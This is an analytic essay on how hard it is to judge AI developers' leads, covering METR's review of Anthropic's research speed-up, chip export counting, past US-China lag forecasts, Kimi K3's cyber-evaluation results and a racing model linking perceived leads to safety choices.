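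Loss also does not measure progress made after the first stage of training. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on AECI. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, below o1 and o3. A rival that tracked OpenAI's loss in 2024 would have thought the company was making little progress while it was developing reasoning models.

In 2026 the same rival would have made the opposite mistake. Cotra and colleagues, who work at METR, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, but the rise in its capability index scores did not accelerate nearly as much. Someone who treated loss as a measure of capability would have concluded that OpenAI was pulling away from competitors that may have been improving in ways that loss doesn't capture.

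Open-weight developers are easier to observe in this respect. If Moonshot releases a model's weights from before reinforcement learning, Anthropic can measure the model's loss on Anthropic's own test text and see where that loss falls on Anthropic's curve. Moonshot can't do the same with Claude because Claude's weights aren't public.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

The speed-up from using AI in research is probably the hardest of these quantities to judge from outside, because it depends on what happens inside the company every day. METR was able to look. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results:

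- Since October 2025, Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- METR's overall judgement was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.
- METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

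When METR included models from all developers, it found an acceleration of only 1.4 times, which could suggest that Anthropic is pulling ahead of the others. METR suggests instead that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do. Even evaluators with months of access to one laboratory can't easily tell whether its lead is growing, because they lack the same access to the others.

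Many outsiders had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz writes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial one. Anthropic's report on Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's, came closer, with an estimate of at least 1.5 times.

Anthropic's own staff were also unsure how much AI had sped up their research. In August the company reported publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public statement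 wasn't false, but readers would probably have imagined a number well below 1.97.

Anthropic had also asked its employees how much AI helped them. METR (2026) concluded in May that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such surveys poorly. A rival that obtained the survey would have learned little about how fast Anthropic was really progressing.

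The uncertainty in METR's estimate makes a large difference to the estimated lead. Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's effective compute, and both were growing tenfold a year until the leader sped up. The table shows the lead one year later, assuming test scores rise in step with the logarithm of effective compute.

| Leader's speed-up | Lead if the follower sped up equally | Lead if the follower did not speed up |
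|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 9 months | 16 months |
| 1.9 times | 6 months | 23 months |
| 3 times | 4 months | 36 months |

METR's figures for Anthropic narrow down the row, but we would need a similar assessment of the follower to choose the column. The leader has the same problem, because it can't work out from its own internal data how fast anyone else is moving.

### Secrecy that hides the lead it protects

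METR could publish its main conclusions in the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), but it reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic described them as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

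Keeping research details private is a sensible precaution, because a competitor that knew where Anthropic's research had stalled could avoid the same dead ends. But an outsider needs these details to judge how long Anthropic's lead will last, and the most useful ones are also the most likely to shorten the lead if published. If progress depends on algorithms that nobody else has found, the lead may grow. If Anthropic has run into a bottleneck that its rivals haven't reached yet, they may soon catch up.

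Secrecy hurts the leader too. Suppose Anthropic wanted to convince a regulator that it could delay a model by two months without losing its lead. It couldn't show its full evidence publicly without helping its competitors, and they wouldn't show theirs, so Anthropic would have to guess how far along they were. Secrecy also makes it easy to exaggerate, because a company with no important secrets can hint that it has some, and outsiders can't easily prove otherwise.

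An evaluator that worked inside several laboratories could compare them without passing on their methods. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to admit such evaluators, according to 机器之心. METR's experience suggests that this access has limits, because Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety when METR was halfway through its work. METR also notes that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions, which gives any evaluator some reason to soften its criticism.

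### Counting chips across a border

American evaluators do not work inside DeepSeek, nor do Chinese evaluators work inside Anthropic, so governments rely more heavily on things they can count from a distance, especially chips. To estimate China's stock of chips, an analyst has to add up licensed imports, domestic production and smuggled chips, then allow for those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

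The parts of a rival's chip supply differ in how much evidence they leave. Licensed sales appear in a chipmaker's accounts; Nvidia, for example, earned $2.4 billion from China in one quarter. Chips made domestically cross no border, so they leave no customs record. Smugglers try to leave no record, but the trade statistics of countries along the route can expose them. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia.

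That is more than Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter, and it covers only one route. At an assumed $30,000 each, $3 billion would buy 100,000 chips; at $20,000 it would buy 150,000, and at $40,000 it would buy 75,000. If the chips matched the H100 and one company had them all, even 75,000 would be three times the number Nesov now thinks Anthropic used to train Opus 4.x. In practice many buyers probably share them, and trade statistics can't show who the buyers are or whether the chips are in one data centre or fifty. The estimated number of smuggled chips may therefore be small compared with a country's total stock but still large enough to matter for a single training run.

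Suppose analysts believe that American developers have ten times as much effective compute as Chinese ones. If they have missed half of China's chips, the true ratio is five. If half of the Chinese chips they counted are idle, broken or much slower than they think, it is twenty. To show how much such errors would change the estimated lead, the table gives the lead for each ratio at three growth rates from research on AI progress.

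| Yearly growth in effective compute | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 18 months | 25 months | 33 months |
| 10-fold | 8 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| 26-fold | 6 months | 8 months | 11 months |

At tenfold growth, a fourfold uncertainty about chips only moves the estimated lead from 8 months to 16. The growth rate matters more, so even an agency that counted every chip in China could misjudge the lead by more than a year.

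American officials have also offered an explanation for Chinese progress that doesn't depend on the number of chips. In September 2026, three agencies described distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' strategy, which implied that these companies could do more than their own compute would suggest. If the agencies are right, Chinese models will arrive earlier than an analyst would forecast from chips alone, much as the Soviet bomb arrived earlier than the CIA forecast from uranium ore.

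Chinese observers benefit from how much American companies and evaluators publish about themselves. 机器之心 reported Anthropic's three internal models within hours of Kaplan's article, and told its readers it was now beyond dispute that OpenAI and Anthropic both had models much stronger than their public products. A Chinese developer that had measured itself against Fable 5.2 could see that it was further behind than it thought. It could also take some encouragement from McCandlish's disclosure, since a model near the frontier apparently needs less compute than most people had assumed.

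The same disclosure makes a secret programme harder to rule out. backslashN worries that monitors who look for very large computing clusters could miss a rival that trains a dangerous model on a smaller cluster. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and the new methods are three times as efficient, a secret project using them would still need 10^26 operations to match it, and more to match Fable 5.2.

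### Are chips a good measure of strength?

The case for counting chips rests partly on researchers' repeated finding that language models improve predictably as developers use more compute. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) traces how this finding entered American policy. Ben Buchanan, whose work influenced that policy, argued that compute gave the United States a uniquely durable advantage because advanced chips come from few places and governments can control their export. Chips are also physical objects, so officials can license or inspect them much more easily than algorithms.

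Gupta and Reddie think this convenience has misled Washington into assuming that the danger of an AI system depends mainly on how much compute went into it. Their evidence includes DeepSeek's R1 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, two leading Chinese models trained on chips that complied with American export rules. They also cite military work that doesn't require a large data centre. Ukraine uses AI models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on processors roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. Zhousidun, a data set of Chinese origin, is for training software to find the radars and missile systems on American and allied destroyers.

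The military examples are convincing evidence that a rival's chip stock is a poor guide to the danger it poses. A navy that wants to know whether a rival can target its ships will learn almost nothing from how many H200s the rival has. But the examples don't show that chips are a poor guide to who has the best general-purpose model, because developers don't build frontier language models on the kind of processor used in a Ukrainian drone. The Chinese models are more relevant to that question, but they show only that the permitted chips were good enough to train a strong model. A developer with ten times as many might still gain an advantage.

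If frontier models need fewer than 10^26 operations, as McCandlish's figures suggest, the compute for a single training run is a poor measure of a developer's strength. The total stock of chips still matters, because developers need chips for much more than training runs. That stock is therefore better evidence of what a rival could do over the next few years than of what it can do today. Tests of a rival's released models are more direct evidence of its present ability, though they miss whatever it has held back.

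A count of chips measures capacity, which a government may not fully use. Overlooking this was part of the error behind the missile gap, which satellites corrected by photographing launch sites. A photograph of a data centre reveals less. It can show the building, and perhaps its power supply and cooling, but not whether the chips inside are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

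## What AI leaders and forecasters said about the lead, and what followed

AI rivals hide so much that anyone estimating how far apart they are has to guess. AI executives and analysts have often guessed in public, and we can compare their statements with the models that came out afterwards. Some thought the leaders were years ahead, while others thought the lead had already gone. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, held both views within about six months.

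### Two forecasts from 2023

In early April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, told colleagues in an internal document that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", meaning an advantage that competitors couldn't easily overcome. After the document leaked, Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, and Fortune (2023) named Sernau as the author. Sernau worried about the hobbyists and university researchers who were adapting Meta's leaked LLaMA model. He thought Google's models were still slightly better but the gap was "closing astonishingly quickly".

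Sernau's evidence came from very cheap models. Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter model that cost $300 to train, came close to Google's chatbot Bard when GPT-4 graded their answers. Koala cost $100, and more than half the time people either preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference. Sernau called the grading of Vicuna "suspect" but concluded that the best adapted models were "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". He also thought giant models were slowing Google down.

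Later tests didn't support Sernau. Cloutier and colleagues compared the models of that period on school mathematics, programming, trivia and multiple-choice questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from early 2023, scored 75.7, while Llama 2, the first open-weight model to approach the frontier, scored 39.9 that summer. No open-weight model closed this gap until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, about 15 months after Sernau's document. It had about thirty times as many parameters as Vicuna, so open-weight developers caught up by building the kind of giant model he had warned against. Koala's testers had probably asked everyday questions, on which a small model can imitate ChatGPT's style without having its abilities.

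Sernau was more accurate about how knowledge spreads. He wrote that researchers left Google for other companies so regularly that Google should assume its competitors knew everything it knew.

In June 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made almost the opposite forecast at an event in India. DailyAI quotes him saying it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", the large general-purpose models on which other products depend, though he told his listeners to try anyway. According to Storyboard18, the remark was about small teams with limited budgets. When Altman returned to India in February 2025, he suggested that people had taken it out of context. He said that staying at the frontier of pre-trained models was still expensive, but that progress in distillation and small models had made reasoning models "doable".

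DeepSeek had released R1 a few weeks earlier, but R1 doesn't clearly prove Altman wrong. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei estimated that the chips DeepSeek reportedly owned had cost about $1 billion, which is not a limited budget. Altman was mistaken if he meant that nobody could catch OpenAI, but he may still be right if he meant that a small start-up couldn't train a frontier model from scratch. A start-up can now begin with an open-weight model instead.

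### Eric Schmidt's reversal

In May 2024, Schmidt told a conference that the United States was ahead of China in AI by "two or three years, probably", which he called an eternity in his world, Analytics India Magazine reported. He told Bloomberg that he expected the United States to stay far ahead "for a while", according to CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition*.

If Schmidt's lower figure of two years had been right, no Chinese model would have matched the American models of May 2024 until May 2026. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and DeepSeek's V3 roughly matched it about seven months later, in December, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5 on Cloutier and colleagues' tests. Schmidt may instead have meant that Chinese models were as good as American ones had been two or three years earlier. That estimate would have been closer but still too long, because Epoch AI counts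 DeepSeek-V2, also from May 2024, as a match for GPT-4, which was then about 14 months old.

By November Schmidt had changed his mind. The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported that he told a Harvard audience the United States was falling behind, partly because China had invested heavily and had more electricity for training models. In another Bloomberg interview, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he said he had been convinced that China was two to two and a half years behind, but "I'm now wrong", because Chinese companies had released models such as Alibaba's Qwen that rivalled the best American ones.

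Schmidt was right to abandon the old estimate, but he overcorrected in his statement at Harvard. Qwen2.5 was close to GPT-4o, but OpenAI had already released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, in September. No Chinese developer matched o1-preview until R1 came out the following January. Schmidt seems to have noticed that Chinese companies had reached a level that once looked unattainable, but given too little weight to how far the frontier had moved.

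### The DeepSeek R1 shock

Before January 2025, many people believed that a frontier model required billions of dollars and chips that China couldn't legally buy. DeepSeek then released R1, a reasoning model with results similar to o1's. By DeepSeek's account, the final training of V3, the base model for R1, had cost $5.6 million. Nvidia's share price fell about 17 percent, evidently because investors feared that AI developers would need fewer chips.

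Amodei published his essay days later. He objected that people were comparing the cost of one training run with everything American companies spent on chips and research. He wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, not billions. He thought V3 was the real achievement and should have attracted attention when it came out a month earlier. R1 added a second stage of training that was probably cheap at the time, because nobody had yet spent much on that method.

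He also argued that V3's cost was roughly in line with ordinary progress. He estimated that the cost of training a model of fixed quality falls about fourfold a year. V3 came out most of a year after the American models it resembled, so it should have cost a quarter to a third as much to train. He judged that V3 was also somewhat worse than those models, by about as much as halving the compute would explain, which lowers the expected cost to roughly an eighth of theirs. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost $40 million, a model like V3 should have cost about $5 million, close to what DeepSeek reported.

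Outsiders can't fully check this calculation, because Amodei didn't disclose what Sonnet cost and the factor of two was his own guess. But if it's roughly right, the shock came largely from a fall in costs that all developers shared, and DeepSeek was the first to show the public how large it was. An American company could use the same savings to train a better model for the same money. Amodei wrote that companies normally did this, and that the news was that a Chinese company had demonstrated the savings.

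R1's measured lag was 130 days by Raschka's method and 8.5 months on Cloutier and colleagues' tests. Both figures were much shorter than the two or three years Schmidt had claimed, so people who had believed him had good reason to be surprised. Those who concluded that China had drawn level were also mistaken, because R1 was still behind.

Amodei estimated that V3 performed close to American models "7-10 months older". V3 matched GPT-4o after seven months, and another published measurement puts it 9.8 months behind, so his range fits both. He compared the training dates of DeepSeek's and Anthropic's models rather than their release dates, which avoids the distortion from models that a company holds back. He was less accurate in expecting that rising training costs would quickly end the period in which several companies could produce good reasoning models. In 2026 at least four Chinese companies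 were still producing them.

### The Kimi K3 shock

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Hours later, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington, but cautioned that early tests might overstate the model's reliability in real work. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* said K3 had "all but erased" the American lead. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported that analysts thought it could narrow the gap within "weeks".

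DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) described China as going from up to five years behind to just a few months "in what seems like the blink of an eye". No lag measured since 2023 comes close to five years. K3 looked like a sudden leap partly because that starting estimate was too high.

Much of the excitement came from coding tests. In blind comparisons, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for building the visible parts of websites. Moonshot published results for 35 tests. By scaling01's count, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tests measured vision or multi-step computer tasks, few involved serious mathematics, and none covered hacking, biology or very long documents. On FrontierMath, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

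A week after the announcement, the British and American testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave K3 the same simulated 32-step attack on a company network that Britain's AISI had used to test DeepSeek V4 Pro. K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable models did so in six and seven. On 41 tasks exploiting flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google Chrome, K3 never ran code of its choice, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on 20.

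These results contradict the claim that K3 had nearly erased the American lead, at least in hacking. They don't measure the lag in months, and the institutes called them preliminary because they could run only a few tests. K3 still did better than GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, which reached step 11 on average.

The results are also weak evidence about which models were more useful to criminals. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have those safeguards on. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, and Moonshot was about to let anyone download it. If each attempt had a one-in-ten chance of success, independent of the others, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The one-in-ten rate comes from a single success,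 though, and nobody was defending the simulated network.

K3's overall lag depended on the index, as V4 Pro's had. scaling01 calculated that K3 was about a month and a half behind the frontier on the Artificial Analysis index and around five months behind on Epoch AI's. Raschka puts the lag at 95 days when Moonshot released the weights. K3 was much closer to the frontier than its hacking results alone suggested, but it wasn't level on any overall measure.

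The excitement about K3 continued after its ranking fell. According to ABC News' *China closes the technology gap with the US* (2026), an Associated Press story from mid-September, K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by September, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. scaling01 thinks at least one of the models that overtook it, Fable 5.1, had probably finished training before K3 appeared. Some people who declared the lead almost gone may therefore have compared a new Chinese model with American models that were about to be replaced.

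### Rivalry between American companies

American companies have misjudged each other too, although their executives rarely say in public how many months ahead they are. Sernau thought Google and OpenAI were both losing to open models, but nearly three years later Google's recovery had alarmed OpenAI. Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026) credits Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, with making OpenAI declare a "code red".

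It was also easy to dismiss Google too early. In July 2026, scaling01 found that Google had fallen behind Chinese developers on the Artificial Analysis index and thought Google's trend didn't look good. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that by late October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Google was still slightly behind the best Chinese model, as was OpenAI.

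Whether Anthropic was pulling away from OpenAI in July depended on the measure. The two companies were improving at almost the same rate on the Artificial Analysis index, but on Epoch AI's index Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year and OpenAI 14.3. Much of that difference came from one model, Mythos Preview, whose score scaling01 had to estimate. Without that model, Anthropic's rate fell to 18.1.

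These leads can also be short. In the current era of AI agents, which Cloutier and colleagues date from the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have released a leading model every 51 days on average, down from 120 days in the preceding era of reasoning models. An executive who correctly claims to be ahead of the other company could be wrong within two months.

Test scores may not show which company is winning customers. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on tests by Cloutier and colleagues, who still think Anthropic had the better product because it had worked hard on the software around the model. A rival that followed only the scores would have underestimated Anthropic's commercial lead.

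### Forecasts of the lag itself

In mid-2026, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, used a chart of open-weight models' lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to forecast when they would catch up. The lag had been shrinking since summer 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero around 3 December 2026.

Dborin didn't believe it and repeated the analysis on 18 of Artificial Analysis's measures. He found that open-weight models' average lag had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. Their lag in coding had fallen quickly, from 15 months to one or two, but it had grown somewhat in most other areas. He concluded that the same data could support a forecast of either parity by Christmas or a permanent five-month lag.

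The straight line was surprisingly accurate for a while. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the same index when Moonshot introduced it on 23 October. The only American model ahead of it was Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which scored 58 and was less than two months old. But on 3 December, Raschka put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on a related index built for comparisons over time. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives a gap of 11 to 12 points on the Intelligence Index by then, up from 3 points in October. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 since October. Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests in the Intelligence Index, so the two gaps may not be strictly comparable.

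Raschka's figures also show that American open-weight developers were further from parity than Chinese ones, since Amazon's Ergo trailed K3.1 Pro by about three months. Treating "open" and "Chinese" as the same thing would hide this difference.

scaling01 made more careful forecasts in July, but they also depended on the index. If the trends on the Artificial Analysis index continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027. On Epoch AI's index, they never would. On that index, scaling01 expected a Chinese model to match Mythos Preview by 7 March 2027, with a 90 percent interval from late December 2026 to mid-June. Following Moonshot's own trend instead gave 23 December. These forecasts name a measure and a date, so anyone will be able to check them. The intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat Mythos Preview's score as exactly 161 when it could plausibly be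 anywhere from 158 to 166.

Nathan Lambert wrote in *What comes next with open models*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, that open models had always been 6 to 18 months behind and that this lag was more likely to grow than shrink. He thought the best training material was moving to areas such as law and health care, where developers couldn't simply collect it from the public web. He also thought distillation was becoming harder, because much of what made coding agents good came from private training environments.

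By mid-2026, the leaders' margin hadn't clearly grown. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert found it surprising that their greater compute had not widened it, especially since the second half of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag had barely changed. Lambert's figure of 6 to 18 months was longer than most lags that others measured on public tests. He may have been right about everyday work if, as he thinks, closed models have useful qualities that tests don't capture.

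The lack of growth is less surprising if the ratio of the leaders' effective compute to the followers' stayed roughly constant. Lambert still expected American laboratories to pull clearly ahead, partly because they can learn from customers who use their coding agents at work. He also expected Chinese companies to run short of money, perhaps as early as late 2026, and to fall behind three to nine months later.

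### Closing in, or slipping nine months behind

In autumn 2026, confident news reports disagreed about whether the American lead over China in AI was shrinking or growing. In September, ABC News reported experts' view that China appeared to be erasing the lead. Tom's Hardware reported an estimate by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) wrote on the same site, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

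On 19 November an American rule took effect that restricts Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power in foreign data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing people familiar with the companies' plans, reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects twelve or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Zhipu AI, which also goes by the name Z.AI, meant to bring out GLM-5.5, its next top model, in November. It missed that date partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, and one source thought the new rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later.

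The reports from September and November don't necessarily conflict, since four months was a measurement of the lag and nine months was a forecast. The forecast could come true without Chinese research slowing down. By Raschka's measure, K3.1 Pro had matched a level that the frontier first reached at the start of September 2026, so the lag would reach nine months if no better open-weight Chinese model appeared before June 2027. If Moonshot kept to its usual six-month interval, a new model would arrive in the spring and reduce the lag again, but with a twelve-month interval that might not happen.

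Z.AI's delay counts somewhat against one of Lambert's bets, that changes in distillation would not decide the balance between leaders and followers. But a delayed model may still perform well. Z.AI released another model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, and said a new design let it perform like a model with two or three trillion parameters, though it has only 750 billion.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what Chinese companies can do with their own chips, staff and data from what they get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and other means. A measured lag combines the two. Forecasters who agree on today's lag can therefore disagree about next year's, if they disagree about how much of the American help will stop.

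### Which way the errors lean

The table compares the main judgements with later evidence. "Too short" means that the speaker underestimated the leader's advantage.

| Date | Judgement | What later evidence showed | Estimated lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Sernau: adapted open models almost match ChatGPT | Open-weight models matched GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024 | Too short |
| June 2023 | Altman: small teams can't compete at training foundation models | DeepSeek caught up, but wasn't a small team | Unclear |
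| May 2024 | Schmidt: China is two or three years behind | A Chinese model matched GPT-4o in seven months | Too long |
| November 2024 | Schmidt: the United States is falling behind | A Chinese model matched o1-preview two months later | Too short |
| January 2025 | Amodei: V3 resembles American models 7 to 10 months older | About 7 to 10 months | About right |
| January 2026 | Hassabis: China may be only months behind | 4 months on one index, 8 to 10 on private tests | Right, but vague |
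| Mid-2026 | Straight line tested by Dborin: no lag on 3 December | 93 days | Too short |
| July 2026 | Axios: K3 all but erased the American lead | About 1.5 to 5 months, and well behind in hacking | Too short |
| November 2026 | Ahmed: China may fall up to nine months behind | Not yet known | Not yet known |

Hassabis said on a CNBC podcast that China trailed Western AI by "a matter of months", and that Chinese models were closer than people had expected a year or two earlier (Gülen, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO claims China trails Western AI by only months*). "A matter of months" could mean anything from two to eleven, so his estimate was unlikely to be wrong.

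Most of the clear errors in the table are underestimates of the lead, but this doesn't show that people usually underestimate it. People who assume the lead is safe may never say so, while claims that it has vanished make news. The reactions to R1 and K3 suggest that many investors and officials had believed in a longer lead without ever stating a number. If those beliefs had been recorded, the table might include many more overestimates.

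Schmidt overestimated the lead when Chinese companies had not recently surprised anyone, and several of the underestimates came after a follower released a strong model. The measured lag does drop on the day of such a release and then grows, but it changes far too little to explain estimates that went from two years to nothing. People seem to have noticed the new model and forgotten that the leader would soon have one as well. American intelligence agencies may have overcorrected in a similar way after the Soviet surprises of 1949 and 1957.

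The shared-circumstance effect would have made leaders more confident as AI became easier to build. Altman's remark fits that, but Sernau's document doesn't, because he thought cheap training helped Google's competitors. A few statements can't confirm or refute the effect, especially when the people who made them had other reasons to sound confident or worried.

### Belief and self-interest

A company can gain from claiming a long lead or a short one, depending on the audience. Investors want to hear that competitors can't catch up. Legislators are more likely to act if they think competitors are close but the government could still hold them back.

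Anthropic has argued for tighter export controls while giving different assessments of the threat from Chinese rivals. In January 2025, Amodei wrote that many claims about DeepSeek's threat to American leadership were "greatly overstated", and that export controls mattered more than ever. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Anthropic told policymakers that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation, and again asked for tighter controls. Anthropic may have sincerely believed both assessments, because chips could matter whether the follower is near or far. But since it made the same request both times, we can infer little from the request about how large Anthropic thought its lead was.

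Schmidt's interests could also have biased him in either direction. He had invested in Anthropic and had chaired a national commission on AI and security, according to the news site this.kiji.is. An investor might exaggerate the American lead, while a campaigner for more government effort might play it down. In 2024 he first described a large lead and later a smaller one, but new Chinese models had appeared in between and he openly admitted his mistake, so a real change of mind is at least as likely as a change of tactics.

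In a written statement for the US Senate, Schmidt reported that supporters of closed models expected them to surpass open models in capability within two or three years. He was describing one side of a debate, but a reader could easily quote this as his own forecast.

Chinese companies have similar reasons to look close to the frontier. Lambert thinks they focus slightly more on test scores than American companies do, because being seen to keep up helps them raise money and attract users. Moonshot was planning to sell shares in Hong Kong, DW reported, and its own tests put K3.1 Pro about level with Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. DeepSeek, by contrast, was if anything too modest about V4 Pro in its technical report.

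Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that American laboratories were "clearly worried" about Chinese models, since otherwise their chief executives would have little reason to lobby against open weights. This is plausible, but a company might also lobby against a cheap competitor that was a year behind, because many customers don't need the best model. Krikorian also isn't neutral, because Mozilla supports open software.

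Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. OpenAI has accused Chinese companies of distilling its models, yet Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, said he didn't think distillation could explain K3's performance. Sernau's document is useful for a similar reason, since he wrote it for colleagues rather than investors, although he was also urging Google to publish more of its models. People familiar with Moonshot said it expected twelve months between releases, which is awkward news for a company about to sell shares. They might still have hoped to show Beijing how much the company needed help, or Washington how much damage the new rule would do.

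## How a mistaken lead changes the incentive to race

Schmidt publicly changed his mind about China with little harm to himself. But a laboratory or government that misjudges its lead may act on the mistake, for instance by rushing out a system that it had time to test. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have studied such choices with mathematical models of races. They chose the numbers for illustration, so the results can show whether a mistake encourages or discourages racing, but not how likely a disaster is in reality.

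### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

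Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between the two teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know the capability gap between them, Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost s − Δ to the follower, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The follower therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as (1 − e) × s is at least s − Δ. Rearranging this gives the most safety the leader can afford:

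**s = Δ/e**

If Δ/e is more than 1, the leader takes complete precautions. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds the follower's choice, (1 − e) × Δ/e. The follower loses, but its choice matters because a more careful follower would allow the leader to be more careful too.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, the leader chooses a precaution level of 0.4 and the follower chooses 0.2. Their scores are then equal. If we assume the leader wins ties, the risk of disaster is 60 percent. If the gap were 0.5, the leader could take complete precautions and the risk would be zero.

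### What happens when the leader is wrong

Both teams in this calculation know the true gap. Suppose instead that the leader believes the gap is 0.1 when it is really 0.2. It chooses a safety level of 0.2 and wins, because the follower couldn't overtake it even by taking no precautions. But the risk of disaster is now 80 percent. If the leader had known the true gap, it would still have won, and the risk would have been 60 percent.

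A leader that believes the gap is 0.3 sets its precautions at 0.6 and loses. The risk then depends on the follower. If the follower has already settled on 0.2, it wins with an 80 percent risk of disaster. If it can see the leader's choice, it can win by going only slightly below 0.4, and the risk is about 60 percent, the same as without the mistake. The overconfident leader's extra caution doesn't make the race any safer, because only the winner's precautions count.

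When the follower can respond, a small overestimate is more dangerous than a large one. A leader that believes the gap is 0.21 chooses a safety level of 0.42. The follower must then go below 0.22 to win, which makes the risk about 78 percent. A leader that believes the gap is 0.5 takes complete precautions, so the follower can win with a safety level of almost 0.8, and the risk falls to about 20 percent. This assumes that the leader doesn't notice in time. If it does, it will cut its own precautions and the follower will cut further, until they are back at 0.4 and 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues describe this process, in which each team repeatedly gives up a little safety in response to the other.

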